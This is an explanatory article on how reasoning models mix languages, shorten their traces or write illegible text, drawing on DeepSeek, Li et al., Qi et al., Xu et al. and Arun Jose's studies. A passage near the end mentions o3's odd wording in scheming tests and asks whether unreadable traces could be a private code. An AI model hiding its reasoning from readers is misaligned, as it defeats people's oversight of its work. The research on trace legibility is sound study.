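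DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in the same trace. Its traces were also hard to read. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first trained the model on readable examples, some of them R1-Zero traces that people had corrected. It then added a reward during reinforcement learning, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as the proportion of words in the target language:

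language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 1,000 words with 900 in English would score 0.9 on an English question.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept to one language with it. With the reward, the model's mathematics scores were about the same and its coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

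### Whether switching helps

The small loss raised the possibility that mixing languages is useful. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. On 500 mathematics problems, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts and 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. They found four common kinds of switch. In the translated examples below, the words in italics were in English and the rest was in Chinese.

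| Kind of switch | Example |
|---|---|
| A short phrase that is clearer or takes fewer tokens | When x = 0, the division becomes *undefined* |
| A technical term | I remember there's a *Pythagorean identity* |
| A stock phrase from reasoning or answers | *Wait a minute*, I need to confirm this conclusion |
| A complete change of language when stuck | Maybe I still need to simplify. Or, *maybe I made a mistake* |

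Li and colleagues then blocked every English word but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy on the Chinese prompts fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. It had probably seen more questions of that kind in Chinese, yet it still tended to switch to English when English was allowed.

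The drop in accuracy on the first set may not come entirely from losing a useful language. If a model habitually writes "wait a minute" in English before it checks a step, blocking those words may also stop some of the checking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint itself could reduce accuracy.

They also tried to predict which switches would help. For each possible switch, they had the model finish the problem with and without it. A switch counted as beneficial if the model was correct only with it, and harmful if the model was correct only without it. They trained a probe to predict a switch's effect from the model's internal activity, and used the probe to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on the 500 problems and 2.92 on the exam questions.

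These gains are weak evidence that switch points are predictable. They varied a good deal with how the researchers divided the problems between training and testing. On the exam questions, accuracy rose even though the probe's score for telling good switches from bad was almost zero. On AIME problems, the largest gain was 3.33 points, or one problem in 30. The results show only that mixing languages sometimes helps one model with mathematics, not that it is a "deliberate strategy", as Li and colleagues call it.

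They also argue that reinforcement learning causes the mixing. In a small model they followed through training, mixing increased over time, and attempts that mixed languages earned more reward than those that didn't. The explanation is plausible, though they describe it as preliminary. In their own tests, R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1 did, the opposite of what DeepSeek had reported. They suggest this happened because they always had the models choose the most probable token.

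### Reasoning in the user's language

A user who reads only Thai can't check a trace in English. In 2025 Jirui Qi and colleagues tested whether reasoning models could write their traces in the language of the question. Even the best of these models often went back to English or produced fragmented reasoning. Prompts that pushed the models into the user's language made the traces more readable but lowered accuracy. Further training on just 100 examples made the traces match the user's language more often, though some of the accuracy loss remained.

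The models in Qi and colleagues' study resemble an expert explaining their work in a language they learned late, but probably for a different reason. Models are trained on far more worked solutions in English than in most other languages, and developers have rewarded them mostly for reasoning in English. The successful training on 100 examples suggests that part of the problem was habit rather than a lack of ability in the other languages.

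### Shortened text and odd wording

Reasoning text can also become shorter within one language, as Vygotsky thought inner speech does. In 2025 Silei Xu and colleagues told models to keep each reasoning step to about five words. Asked how many lollipops someone gave away if they started with 20 and have 12 left, the model writes little more than "20 − x = 12; x = 8". This shorter reasoning kept most of the benefit on GSM8K, where GPT-4o scored 53.3% without reasoning, 91.1% with about 44 tokens of reasoning, and 95.4% with ordinary reasoning of about 205 tokens.

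The model can leave out the lollipops because the question is still in its input, just as the people waiting for a tram in Vygotsky's example can just say "B". A reader who has the question can fill in what is missing.

Reinforcement learning sometimes produces text that can't be restored in this way. In OpenAI and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, o3's traces repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where their ordinary meanings made little sense. Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that many, though not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. The traces became harder to read on harder questions.

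Jose also tested whether the unreadable text was useful. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts of its trace, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests the model needed something in the unreadable parts. But when he had models attempt the same question repeatedly, the less readable traces were no more likely to lead to a correct answer. These findings are compatible if the unreadable passages mix ordinary partial results with useless words, because deleting a whole passage would then remove the partial results too.

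The useless words could come from reinforcement learning, which makes every token in a successful attempt more likely. A meaningless "vantage" that happens to appear in several successful attempts could become common in the model's reasoning. Jose also considers whether the odd text is a private code. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing only the strange words, leaving the numbers and partial results in place, and checking whether accuracy falls.

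Condensed inner speech is therefore a good analogy for short drafts but a poor one for garbled traces. A person who silently says "interview" can usually explain what they meant, but Jose's findings don't establish that a model's odd words mean anything. Both arise partly because nobody else needs to understand them, since inner speech has no listener and a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a reader can follow the trace. DeepSeek's language reward encourages the model to write for a reader.

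### Whether the content belongs to a language

When a model starts a sentence in Chinese and finishes it correctly in English, the switch suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model is working with something that belongs to neither language. The model may have learned to use the English phrase "Pythagorean identity" inside Chinese sentences, as many engineers do, while the rest of its reasoning still depends on Chinese.

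Internal measurements provide better evidence. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, much of the internal activity for smallness and opposites was the same each time, and other activity determined the language of the answer. Cases of severe aphasia show that people can still do some reasoning after losing most of their language. The choice of language can still matter. A bilingual person may work out an exact sum faster in the language they used at school, and a model may reason better in the language used in most of its training examples.
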